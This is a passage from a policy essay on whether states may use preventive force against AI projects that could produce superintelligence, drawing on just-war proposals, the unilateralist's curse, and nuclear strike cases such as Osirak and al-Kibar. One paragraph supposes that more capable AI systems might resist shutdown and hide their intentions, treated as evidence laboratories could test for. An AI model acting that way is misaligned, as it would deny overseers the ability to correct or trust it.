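| Nobody attacks | Nobody survives to hold an inquiry | There is no inquiry |

A state that wrongly blocks action therefore faces a penalty only if others ignore it and prevent the catastrophe. This is less of a problem for the dangers Buchanan and Keohane had in mind, since most people would survive even a large massacre and could hold the government that blocked action responsible.

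Their rule about planned wrongful acts also fits a careless laboratory poorly, because the laboratory's managers don't plan to harm anyone. Banta (2018) reports in *Grasping neither war nor peace* that Buchanan later defended preventive force against people who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". That wording could cover the laboratory, but someone must still decide how much risk is wrongful.

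### Whom would the penalties deter?

Let *v* be the chance that an inquiry will vindicate an attack, and *F* the penalty if it does not. Consider first a government that wants to cripple a rival's AI industry and will gain *G* whatever the inquiry finds. Leaving aside other costs, it will attack if

*G* > (1 − *v*)*F*.

If the gain is $50 billion and the penalty is $200 billion, it will attack only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of vindication. Without the penalty, it would attack however weak its evidence.

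A government that sincerely fears extinction calculates differently. Suppose the inquiry will vindicate the attack only if the danger was real, and that averting it is worth *B*. The government will then attack if

*vB* > (1 − *v*)*F*.

If it values humanity's survival at $100 trillion, which is less than the world produces in a year, the same penalty will stop it only when *v* is below about 0.2 per cent. These figures are invented, but any penalty a state could pay would be small compared with the loss from extinction.

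Penalties would therefore probably deter opportunists much more than frightened governments. Other states could restrain a frightened government only by showing it, before it attacks, that its evidence is weak, so the hearing is probably more important than the punishment.

### The duty to prevent and the four standards

Feinstein and Slaughter (2004), in *A Duty to Prevent*, propose that states have a collective duty to stop certain governments from acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The duty applies to rulers who face no domestic checks on their power, because outsiders may discover too late what a closed society is doing. Recognising this duty would shift the burden of proof onto the suspected government and make it easier to act early, usually with inspections, sanctions or trade restrictions.

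They prefer that the Security Council authorise any use of force. If it is paralysed, they would turn to the regional organisation most affected, then to another regional organisation such as NATO. A single state or an improvised coalition may act only after trying these options in good faith. They also require that force be a last resort, as limited as possible, and unlikely to make matters worse.

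The duty would do little about the countries most likely to build superintelligence. Feinstein and Slaughter limit it to cases where it can do some good, so it covered Kim Jong Il's North Korea but not China, even under Mao. The United States would also be exempt, because it is an open society. That exemption is reasonable if journalists and opposition politicians can find out what the government is doing, but much less reasonable if the danger is inside a private company that keeps its research secret.

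In the Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), the political scientist Michael Doyle, a former UN official, proposes judging threats by four standards. Lethality is how many people the threat would kill, and likelihood is the probability that it will occur. Legitimacy covers just-war conditions, such as proportionality, along with careful deliberation. Legality concerns whether the target has broken the law and how closely the response follows it. Doyle thinks the American blockade of Cuba in the 1962 missile crisis was justified, but that an invasion would not have been.

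In his example, terrorists who have already attacked American embassies are acquiring a nuclear weapon, and the country sheltering them refuses to intervene. The US president should take the evidence to Congress and then to the Security Council. If a permanent member vetoes action without good reason, the president should ask Congress for a declaration of war, try diplomacy once more, and then order a strike designed to spare civilians. A national commission and an international one would investigate afterwards.

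| | Buchanan and Keohane | Feinstein and Slaughter | Doyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Sudden, massive violations of human rights | Unchecked rulers seeking weapons of mass destruction | Grave threats to a state or its people |
| Who decides if the Council is blocked | A coalition of democracies | A regional organisation, then willing states | The threatened state, with its legislature's consent |
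| Review afterwards | An impartial inquiry that can lead to penalties | None specified | National and international commissions |

Banta describes Doyle's standards as multiplicative, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. This is a problem when the threat is extinction. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so extreme lethality could justify an attack over a danger that almost certainly isn't real. Doyle's approach would need to require a minimum likelihood, however lethal the threat.

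Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, argued against Doyle's exception at the same event. He had met Kim Jong Il in 2000 and heard him make many threats. Koh said a clever lawyer could have argued that attacking North Korea met all four standards, although diplomacy turned out to be the better choice. He would keep a flat ban on unilateral attacks and let a leader who broke it plead necessity afterwards. He preferred the same approach with his son when he and his wife went away for a weekend, forbidding him to use the car and hearing his excuse later rather than listing permitted trips in advance.

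Doyle replied that he too was describing how to break the law, and that a president should have to argue the case before an attack instead of inventing excuses later. A president could follow Doyle's procedure and still treat the attack as illegal. Whether publishing the standards would make attacks more common remains in dispute. Koh's fear that it would is reasonable, since every government could use them, including those least able to judge a threat.

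### Kosovo

In 1999 Serbian forces were attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. NATO expected Russia and China to veto military action, so it began bombing on 24 March without the Security Council's authority. Two days later the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian demand that NATO stop. The campaign lasted 78 days and killed about 500 civilians. Serbian forces drove some 860,000 people out of the province, most of them after the bombing began. The forces then withdrew, and nearly all the refugees returned.

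The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, an inquiry started by the Swedish prime minister, reported in 2000. It judged the bombing illegal because the Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

NATO's campaign had some of the features Buchanan and Keohane want. Koh, who worked for the US government at the time, noted that the United States had to persuade its allies before it could bomb jointly with them. An independent commission also reviewed the campaign, but it could not penalise anyone. When Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, the Court found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the bombing was lawful.

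Kosovo is weaker support for attacking an AI project. By the time the commission reported, there were refugees to interview and graves to examine. If a coalition destroyed a laboratory before anything had gone wrong, the only evidence it could give an inquiry would be a forecast.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 Spanish forces, acting on American intelligence, boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States let the cargo go because no law prohibited the sale. The following year, the United States and ten other countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. Feinstein and Slaughter noted that France and Germany took part despite opposing the Iraq war. Russia joined in 2004, and more than 100 states now support the initiative, though China does not.

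Members promise to search suspicious ships that fly their own flags or enter their ports, and to consider letting other members search their ships at sea. Liberia and Panama, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered, have agreements with the United States that allow boarding within hours of a request. In October 2003 a German shipping company diverted one of its ships to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya's nuclear programme. American officials credited the initiative, but others have described the operation as a separate intelligence effort.

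The initiative can work quickly because it relies on consent and seldom overrides a state's sovereignty. A similar coalition could search for smuggled AI chips, and would be much easier to set up than one for bombing laboratories. But it would have the same limit as the Spanish operation. If a holdout bought chips lawfully and carried them in its own ships, the coalition would have no right to take them.

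### Would powerful states accept the rules?

After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the US government vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and it never paid compensation. Banta reports that Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, doubts that a review body could bind such a state without something close to the power of a world government.

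Buchanan replies that powerful states need allies and credibility, which gives them a reason to accept review. Part of the reason is financial. Other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, but the United States was paying over 80 per cent of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which lacked approval. Governments also sometimes compensate victims to protect a relationship with another state. After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo campaign, the United States agreed to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families.

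These incentives are weakest when a government believes its survival is at stake. They would probably lead a great power to explain its actions, but not to accept a ruling that it must leave a dangerous rival alone.

Allies may also make the same mistakes. Suppose five governments must all agree before an attack, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly seeing a threat. If they judge independently, they will all be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on one American intelligence report, they will all be wrong in one case out of five. Buchanan and Keohane's demand for a diverse group answers this problem well, provided that the group has separate sources of evidence and includes governments with no wish to please the attacker. A group of only American allies would offer little protection.

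Excluded states have a different complaint, that a coalition of democracies would give its members a right to judge other states but deny it to China and Russia. There is also a danger of war, since China may be prepared to fight a coalition that bypasses its veto. The political scientist Inis Claude, whom Buchanan and Keohane cite, compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit because it shuts the Security Council down when the great powers are in sharp conflict.

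Defenders can answer that the Council hears every case first, and that strong states already attack without permission, so weak states would gain from any rules. But Buchanan and Keohane themselves later doubted that a democratic coalition's better decisions would be worth the hostility it would provoke. They came to prefer agreements in which vulnerable democracies consent in advance to be rescued from a coup or mass violence, but a holdout would not sign such an agreement for its AI projects.

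Even a well-judged attack can be followed by a disastrous peace. Banta argues that Buchanan and Doyle pay too little attention to what happens after a war that removes a government. He cites research suggesting that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents, or a million in a country of 50 million. Announcing such a force beforehand would look like a plan for conquest. This objection applies much less to a single raid, unless the coalition must later occupy the country to stop it from rebuilding.

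### How quickly states can agree

All these plans assume that general agreement may come too late. States have sometimes agreed very quickly.

| Measure | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373, against terrorist financing | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Adopted on 28 September 2001 | 17 days |
| Resolution 1540, to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists | American proposal in September 2003 | Adopted in April 2004 | 7 months |
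| Montreal Protocol, to protect the ozone layer | Scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985 | Signed in September 1987 | 2 years and 4 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Opened for signature in September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far |
| Ban on producing nuclear material for weapons | UN General Assembly calls for a treaty in December 1993 | No treaty | Nearly 33 years so far |

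The two Security Council resolutions bound every state at once, without ratification by national parliaments. Both were aimed mainly at terrorists and their suppliers, so no permanent member had to give up anything important. The test-ban treaty would restrain the nuclear powers themselves, and it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. China and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

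The Montreal Protocol did restrict powerful economies. But chemists had warned in 1974 that the ozone layer was at risk, and industry had begun to find substitutes for the harmful chemicals. The protocol could take effect once eleven states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals had ratified it, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A coalition of willing states thus eventually brought in every UN member without force, although no holdout could have ruined the ozone layer quickly.

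Delay therefore seems to depend more on which states must give something up than on how many must agree. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which would be enough time to pass a measure like Resolution 1373 or 1540. But a limit on superintelligence would bind the United States and China most, much as the test-ban treaty binds the nuclear powers. A visible but survivable disaster could change their minds, as the attacks of 2001 did.

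### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China announced regular talks on AI in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised an exchange by November. The name is misleading, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. China's government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both sides also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

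According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, though their interests would not always coincide. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That day, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel had not yet been settled.

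Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

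Keeping humans involved in military decisions does not limit how powerful an AI either country may build. It also would not give other states a say in judging a dangerous project. The incident channel could be more useful in an emergency. If an American company lost control of a system, a prompt warning would let China's leaders base their response on more than guesswork. The company would have to tell Washington, and Washington would have to tell Beijing, perhaps within hours.

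## Who may judge the threat, and how often the judgement is wrong

Other governments could learn what had happened from a prompt warning about an AI accident, but somebody would still have to decide how dangerous it was. Supporters of unilateral action leave that decision to the states that would use force. Defenders of sovereignty would leave it to the Security Council, and Buchanan and Keohane would turn to a group of democracies if a veto blocks the Council. The choice matters even if every government is honest, because how often the judges are wrong depends on how many there are and whether they have to agree.

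### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia because he thought they would do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic person's judgement determines whether it is taken.

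In their model, *N* agents consider the same action, which here could be an attack on a dangerous project. The attack has a true value *V*, which is positive if it would make the world better and negative if it would make it worse. Nobody knows *V*. Each government's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, and it attacks if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too low as too high. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If *V* is negative, the chance that a given government wrongly attacks is

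*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

and the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If the errors in governments' estimates of an attack's value are normally distributed, and the attack is in fact one standard deviation worse than doing nothing, each government has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the attack to be the better choice. With four governments judging independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 50 per cent.

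Suppose five states can each act alone, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one attacks is 41 per cent. With two states it is 19 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. Very few countries could destroy a data centre in the United States or China, but dozens could probably hit one in a small, badly defended state. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst for weak targets, and a rule like MIRI's Article XII makes it worse by giving every member permission to act.

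The unilateralist's curse applies to building dangerous technology as well as to bombing it. If five companies each judge whether their own system is safe to launch, the most confident one launches first. A supporter of force can fairly argue that an attack may be the only remedy for somebody else's unilateral mistake.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) agrees with the theory but thinks institutions usually keep the problem under control. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little damage, because years of trials will expose its side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for unlikely but extreme harms, for poorly regulated fields and for new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

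The model behind the 41 per cent figure assumes that everyone acts for the common good, as a commenter on *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good* pointed out, so the figure is not a forecast of how often governments would attack. Real governments also fear retaliation, which discourages them from attacking, and want to stay ahead of rivals, which may encourage them to attack. Bostrom and colleagues accept that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the number of actions closer to the right level. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not.

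### When every state must agree

Requiring agreement creates the opposite problem. Suppose the threat is real, each of five states has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising it, and all five must agree before anyone acts. They act in only 33 per cent of cases (0.8⁵). In the rest, at least one state fails to recognise the threat and blocks the others.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action, and give the Security Council veto as an example. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements because, it said, the resolution would harm peace talks. That may have been a sincere judgement about the common good, but one government's judgement was enough to block the resolution.

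The table compares several rules, using the same error rates throughout.

| Who decides | Chance of attacking when there is no threat | Chance of acting on a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five states | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 33% |
| Either of two states | 19% | 96% |
| Both of two states | 1% | 64% |
| Any number of states relying on one shared assessment | 10% | 80% |

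A majority rule keeps both mistaken attacks and missed threats fairly rare. Suppose that only one alarm in a hundred concerns a real threat. Letting any of the five states act alone would then produce about 41 mistaken attacks per hundred alarms. A majority rule would produce about one, but with a 6 per cent chance of missing the real threat. Someone who fears extinction might still prefer to let any state act, since almost no real threat would then be missed. Whether that is the better choice depends on how likely a mistaken attack is to start a catastrophic war.

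### Shared intelligence

The good results for a majority depend on the states making their errors independently. If all five rely on one intelligence report, as allies often do, they are all right or wrong together, so the voting rule makes no difference. The chance that at least one of them attacks by mistake falls from 41 to 10 per cent, which removes most of the curse. But a majority now makes mistaken attacks ten times as often as before, so the vote no longer gives any protection. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on teams of AI systems, finds the same pattern with two judges who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If they share their errors, the chance that both are wrong rises from 4 to 20 per cent, and the chance that at least one is wrong falls from 36 to 20 per cent.

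Even partial sharing of sources reduces the benefit of consulting more judges. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. Asking the same model three times barely helped, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Models from different families also made many of the same errors. At the correlations they measured, an unlimited number of judges who were each right 80 per cent of the time would still have between 21 and 90 per cent of a single judge's error. Governments differ from language models, but the same mathematics applies to any panel whose members share their sources, and it would apply directly to governments that asked similar AI systems to interpret their intelligence.

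### What a lone accuser should conclude

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act, or block action, alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to follow it. The agents can share their data and reasoning before deciding. They can each discount their own estimate. Or they can keep their private opinions but leave the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote or by obeying existing law.

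Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a threat is real, and its analysts then report that it is. With the error rates in the table, the government should raise its estimate to 89 per cent. If it then learns that four other governments looked just as carefully and independently and saw no threat, it should lower its estimate to about 2 per cent. By the same reasoning, a government that is alone in vetoing action when all the others see a danger should doubt its own judgement.

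A government can ignore this advice if it is alone because it has evidence the others lack, since their silence is then almost no evidence about the threat. Most governments would like to believe that they are in that position. They could find out by sharing their evidence, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to do because it may expose their sources. Governments that each contribute their own observations will also know more together than any one of them does, whereas circulating a single report only makes them agree. A sensible procedure would have each government record its own judgement before it sees the others'.

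If states defer to a vote, they must settle who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting the vote to those able to act would exclude people who will suffer the consequences, as well as governments that never acquired the means because they thought the action unwise. Under that rule, states with long-range bombers would decide whether to bomb an AI laboratory, and the country where it is located might have no say.

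### Iraq in 2003

In a joint estimate of October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear programme. They thought it had probably stocked 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, but admitted that they had little specific information about the stockpile. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their judgements about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda, although the case for a preventive war depended on those judgements. Vice President Cheney had already said in August that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

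After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned its scientists. Its final report, in 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme by the mid-1990s. The team found a few old chemical shells but no sign that chemical weapons production had resumed. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, so the agencies had some basis for suspecting his intentions, although they were wrong about what he had.

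British, German and other services had made much the same mistake, for several reasons. Nearly all the American evidence of mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence passed his reports to the Americans without letting them question him properly, and his claims reached Britain as well, so agencies that seemed to confirm one another were partly relying on the same source. Analysts were also determined not to underestimate Iraq again, because inspectors had found in 1991 that it was much closer to a bomb than anyone had realised. Saddam misled all the agencies by obstructing inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

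Some specialists saw the weaknesses at the time. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had an active nuclear weapons programme. The CIA took aluminium tubes for parts of uranium centrifuges, but experts at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for rockets. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, visited 411 sites in under four months and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its partners invaded less than two weeks later.

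Iraq therefore fits the unilateralist's curse only partly. The states that invaded were not alone in believing that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Most Western intelligence services would probably have agreed, so a vote among them would have done little to catch the mistake. France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion largely because they wanted inspections to continue. The inspectors came close to catching the mistake because they had searched Iraq themselves.

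### China's nuclear programme, 1960–64

The threat from Iraq was largely imaginary, but China really was building a bomb, and American officials had to judge what it would do with one. President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", one of his advisers recalled. *Whether to “Strangle the Baby in the Cradle”* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. State Department officials worried that a bomb would make communism look like the future, and that China's neighbours would distance themselves from the United States as a result. CIA analysts feared that other countries would want bombs too, and that the more countries had them, the more likely someone would be to do something desperate.

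In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. According to a colleague, Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, listed options including sabotage, a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. American officials and Taiwan's government also discussed a commando raid.

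The Joint Chiefs themselves gave reasons for restraint. In a cover note, General Curtis LeMay called overt force against China unrealistic. Acting alone, the United States would face a strong risk of retaliation and escalation and would struggle to justify the attack to the world. Soviet help might determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender. Kennedy's officials raised the matter with Moscow several times, but the Soviets were not interested.

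Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had been studying the likely effects of a Chinese bomb. He concluded in 1963 that it would change very little, because the United States would remain far stronger and China would still have to fear its response. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes his finding that "present policies require no change". According to the National Security Archive, an American research group, he also thought a bomb would have real value to China in deterring attacks on its own territory. Bundy was still drawn to the use of force. But Kennedy was dead by then, and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, faced an election in November 1964 and wanted no confrontation.

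American intelligence was poor throughout. In July 1963 the agencies admitted in a secret estimate that the gaps in their information "remain substantial" (reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, 1963). They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. Officials thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was too small to produce weapons-grade material, but it was only months away from doing so. A raid planned on this information might have concentrated on the wrong buildings. American analysts were astonished to find that the bomb China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium.

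China promised on the day of the 1964 test never to use nuclear weapons first. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. China has not used a nuclear weapon in war, and its neighbours did not rush to submit to it. Johnson's forecast was much better than Kennedy's, but the CIA's worry about proliferation had some basis. India, which had lost a war to China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan later built a bomb with Chinese help.

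This outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was small. In 1966, during the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, China tested a missile by firing it across its own territory with a live nuclear warhead, and in 1969 it fought Soviet troops on their shared border. Suppose someone in 1964 thought the risk of a Chinese bomb leading to nuclear war was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Sixty years without a nuclear war should lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50 to about 45 per cent, because a 20 per cent risk still leaves an 80 per cent chance of no war. Top officials did, however, greatly overrate the political effects they feared most, and a careful study corrected their view in time.

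### When experts disagree about the danger itself

Inspectors could settle the dispute about Iraq by searching warehouses, and in the Chinese case everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do. But experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be deadly at all.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, who argue for a ban, gathered estimates of the risk from AI. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, spoke in 2023 of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10 to 25 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds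 superintelligence with present methods, while others expect AI to make humanity safer.

These figures do not all measure the same outcome, since a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization", in Amodei's words, might leave survivors. The thousands of survey answers are also not fully independent, because the researchers read the same papers and work in the same industry. They may all overestimate or underestimate the risk for the same reasons.

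These estimates differ enough to change the decision. If a strike halved the danger from AI but added a 2 per cent risk of a war that ended humanity, it would cut the total risk from 20 to 12 per cent on Bengio's figure. At the survey's median, it would cut the total risk by only half a percentage point, and if a government put the danger at 3 per cent, the strike would raise the total risk by that government's own estimate. If each state chooses its own experts, the state with the most pessimistic advisers is the most likely to attack.

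States will not settle such differences by monitoring one another's AI projects, because tests of AI's abilities are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to measure, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

### Evidence before a disaster

A coalition that wants to stop a dangerous project has to establish that the project exists, that it is close to superintelligence, and that the result would probably be fatal. Inspectors can determine whether a site holds chips. They can also judge a system's abilities by testing it and reading the developer's records, but less reliably.

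Showing that it would be fatal is much harder, but the case for alarm would become much stronger if several laboratories, including some run by sceptics, found that more capable systems resisted shutdown more often and hid their intentions better. It would be stronger still if those who predicted these results had recorded their predictions beforehand, and if the sceptics had agreed in advance which results would change their minds. Equally, if systems became easier to control as they became more capable, the pessimists ought to lower their estimates of the danger.

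None of this could show what a superintelligence would do, because the experiments would use weaker systems that people could still switch off. A government could therefore become confident that a project was reckless long before anyone could be confident that it would end in extinction. Evidence of recklessness is a good reason to demand inspections or stop selling chips, but a much weaker reason to start bombing.

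Scientists from countries with no stake in the rivalry could check the evidence, provided the accuser showed it to them and the accused let them into the laboratory. Both sides have reasons for secrecy, because the accuser's evidence may expose a spy and the laboratory's records contain trade secrets. The accuser could also publish its own experts' dissents, which the US government did not do adequately in 2002.

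Outside inspectors can check a government's evidence quickly. In October 2002 the US government obtained documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It gave them to the IAEA in February 2003, and within weeks the agency established that they were forged. No international body has comparable powers to inspect American or Chinese AI companies.

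## What preventive attacks have achieved

A preventive attack can achieve nothing even when the government has judged the threat correctly. The raid may miss part of the project, or it may destroy the whole project but drive the other country to start again in secret. Nobody has bombed an AI laboratory to stop superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which states have carried out since 1942.

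### The statistical record

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when, between 1941 and 2000, states attacked or seriously considered attacking the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader authorised a raid that never happened, one government asked another to help with a raid, or leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for one in private. They then tested which features of the two countries made such cases more likely.

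Earlier violent conflict between the countries, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policies all mattered. The estimate for violent conflict was 2.845 on the model's scale (standard error 1.006), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. The link is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it could be weak or strong. Fox and colleagues re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test the pattern on new cases.

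The study found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation holds states back, but individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. Fear of international condemnation was one reason India never attacked the plant. Since a cancelled raid still counts as serious consideration of an attack, figures that combine plans with attacks may not reflect the effect of fears that stop a government only at the end.

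A second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), examined whether 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 had delayed the target's ability to build a nuclear weapon. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Iranian jets only slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, eight months before Israel destroyed it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed the Iraqi nuclear sites it knew about, but UN inspectors later found more than twenty sites, several of which had not been attacked.

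There are only sixteen cases, and the encouraging result depends on even fewer. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime attacks since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Some of the wartime raids may not have been meant to keep the target from building a bomb. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

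Governments also choose which programmes to attack. If they mostly attack when success looks likely, past results will overstate what an attack on a typical programme would achieve. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, and neither was close to a bomb. Past results may also understate the effect of an attack, because states attack the rulers they fear most. Those rulers may have been unusually determined to get a bomb anyway, so the attack did not necessarily cause whatever they did next. And nobody can count the governments that never started a programme because they expected to be bombed.

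### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor, which had not started operating. Iraq kept its scientists and a small amount of highly enriched uranium that France had delivered as fuel. France at first said it was willing to rebuild the reactor but never did.

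Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs if Israel had not attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, instead finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had not meant to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak, but wanted experience it could use if it ever obtained a larger reactor without inspectors.

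Saddam ordered a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, and work on a weapon had begun by 1987. Despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the program in 1991. Inspectors then found and dismantled what the bombing had missed.

Supporters of the raid reply that Saddam had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. If Iraq would have started a secret programme anyway, the raid did help, because Iraq would otherwise have had the reactor too. But according to Braut-Hegghammer's evidence, Iraq started the secret programme in response to the raid. The decade that followed without an Iraqi bomb can't be counted as a ten-year delay, because Iraq might not have built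 one in that time even without the raid.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

Syria secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the US Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but he feared the reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel.

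Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007, before it had begun to operate. Syria did not retaliate, denied that the building had been a reactor, and bulldozed the site. IAEA inspectors visited in 2008 and found traces of uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

The raid on al-Kibar looks like the most successful of the attacks, since no evidence has emerged that Syria tried to rebuild. It is uncertain how much of that success was due to the raid, because Syria depended on a foreign supplier whose role was now public, and from 2011 a civil war would have made any large nuclear project very difficult. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured the area around al-Kibar. Without the raid, it might have captured a finished reactor, which counts in the raid's favor even if the Syrian government would never have built a bomb.

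### Stuxnet

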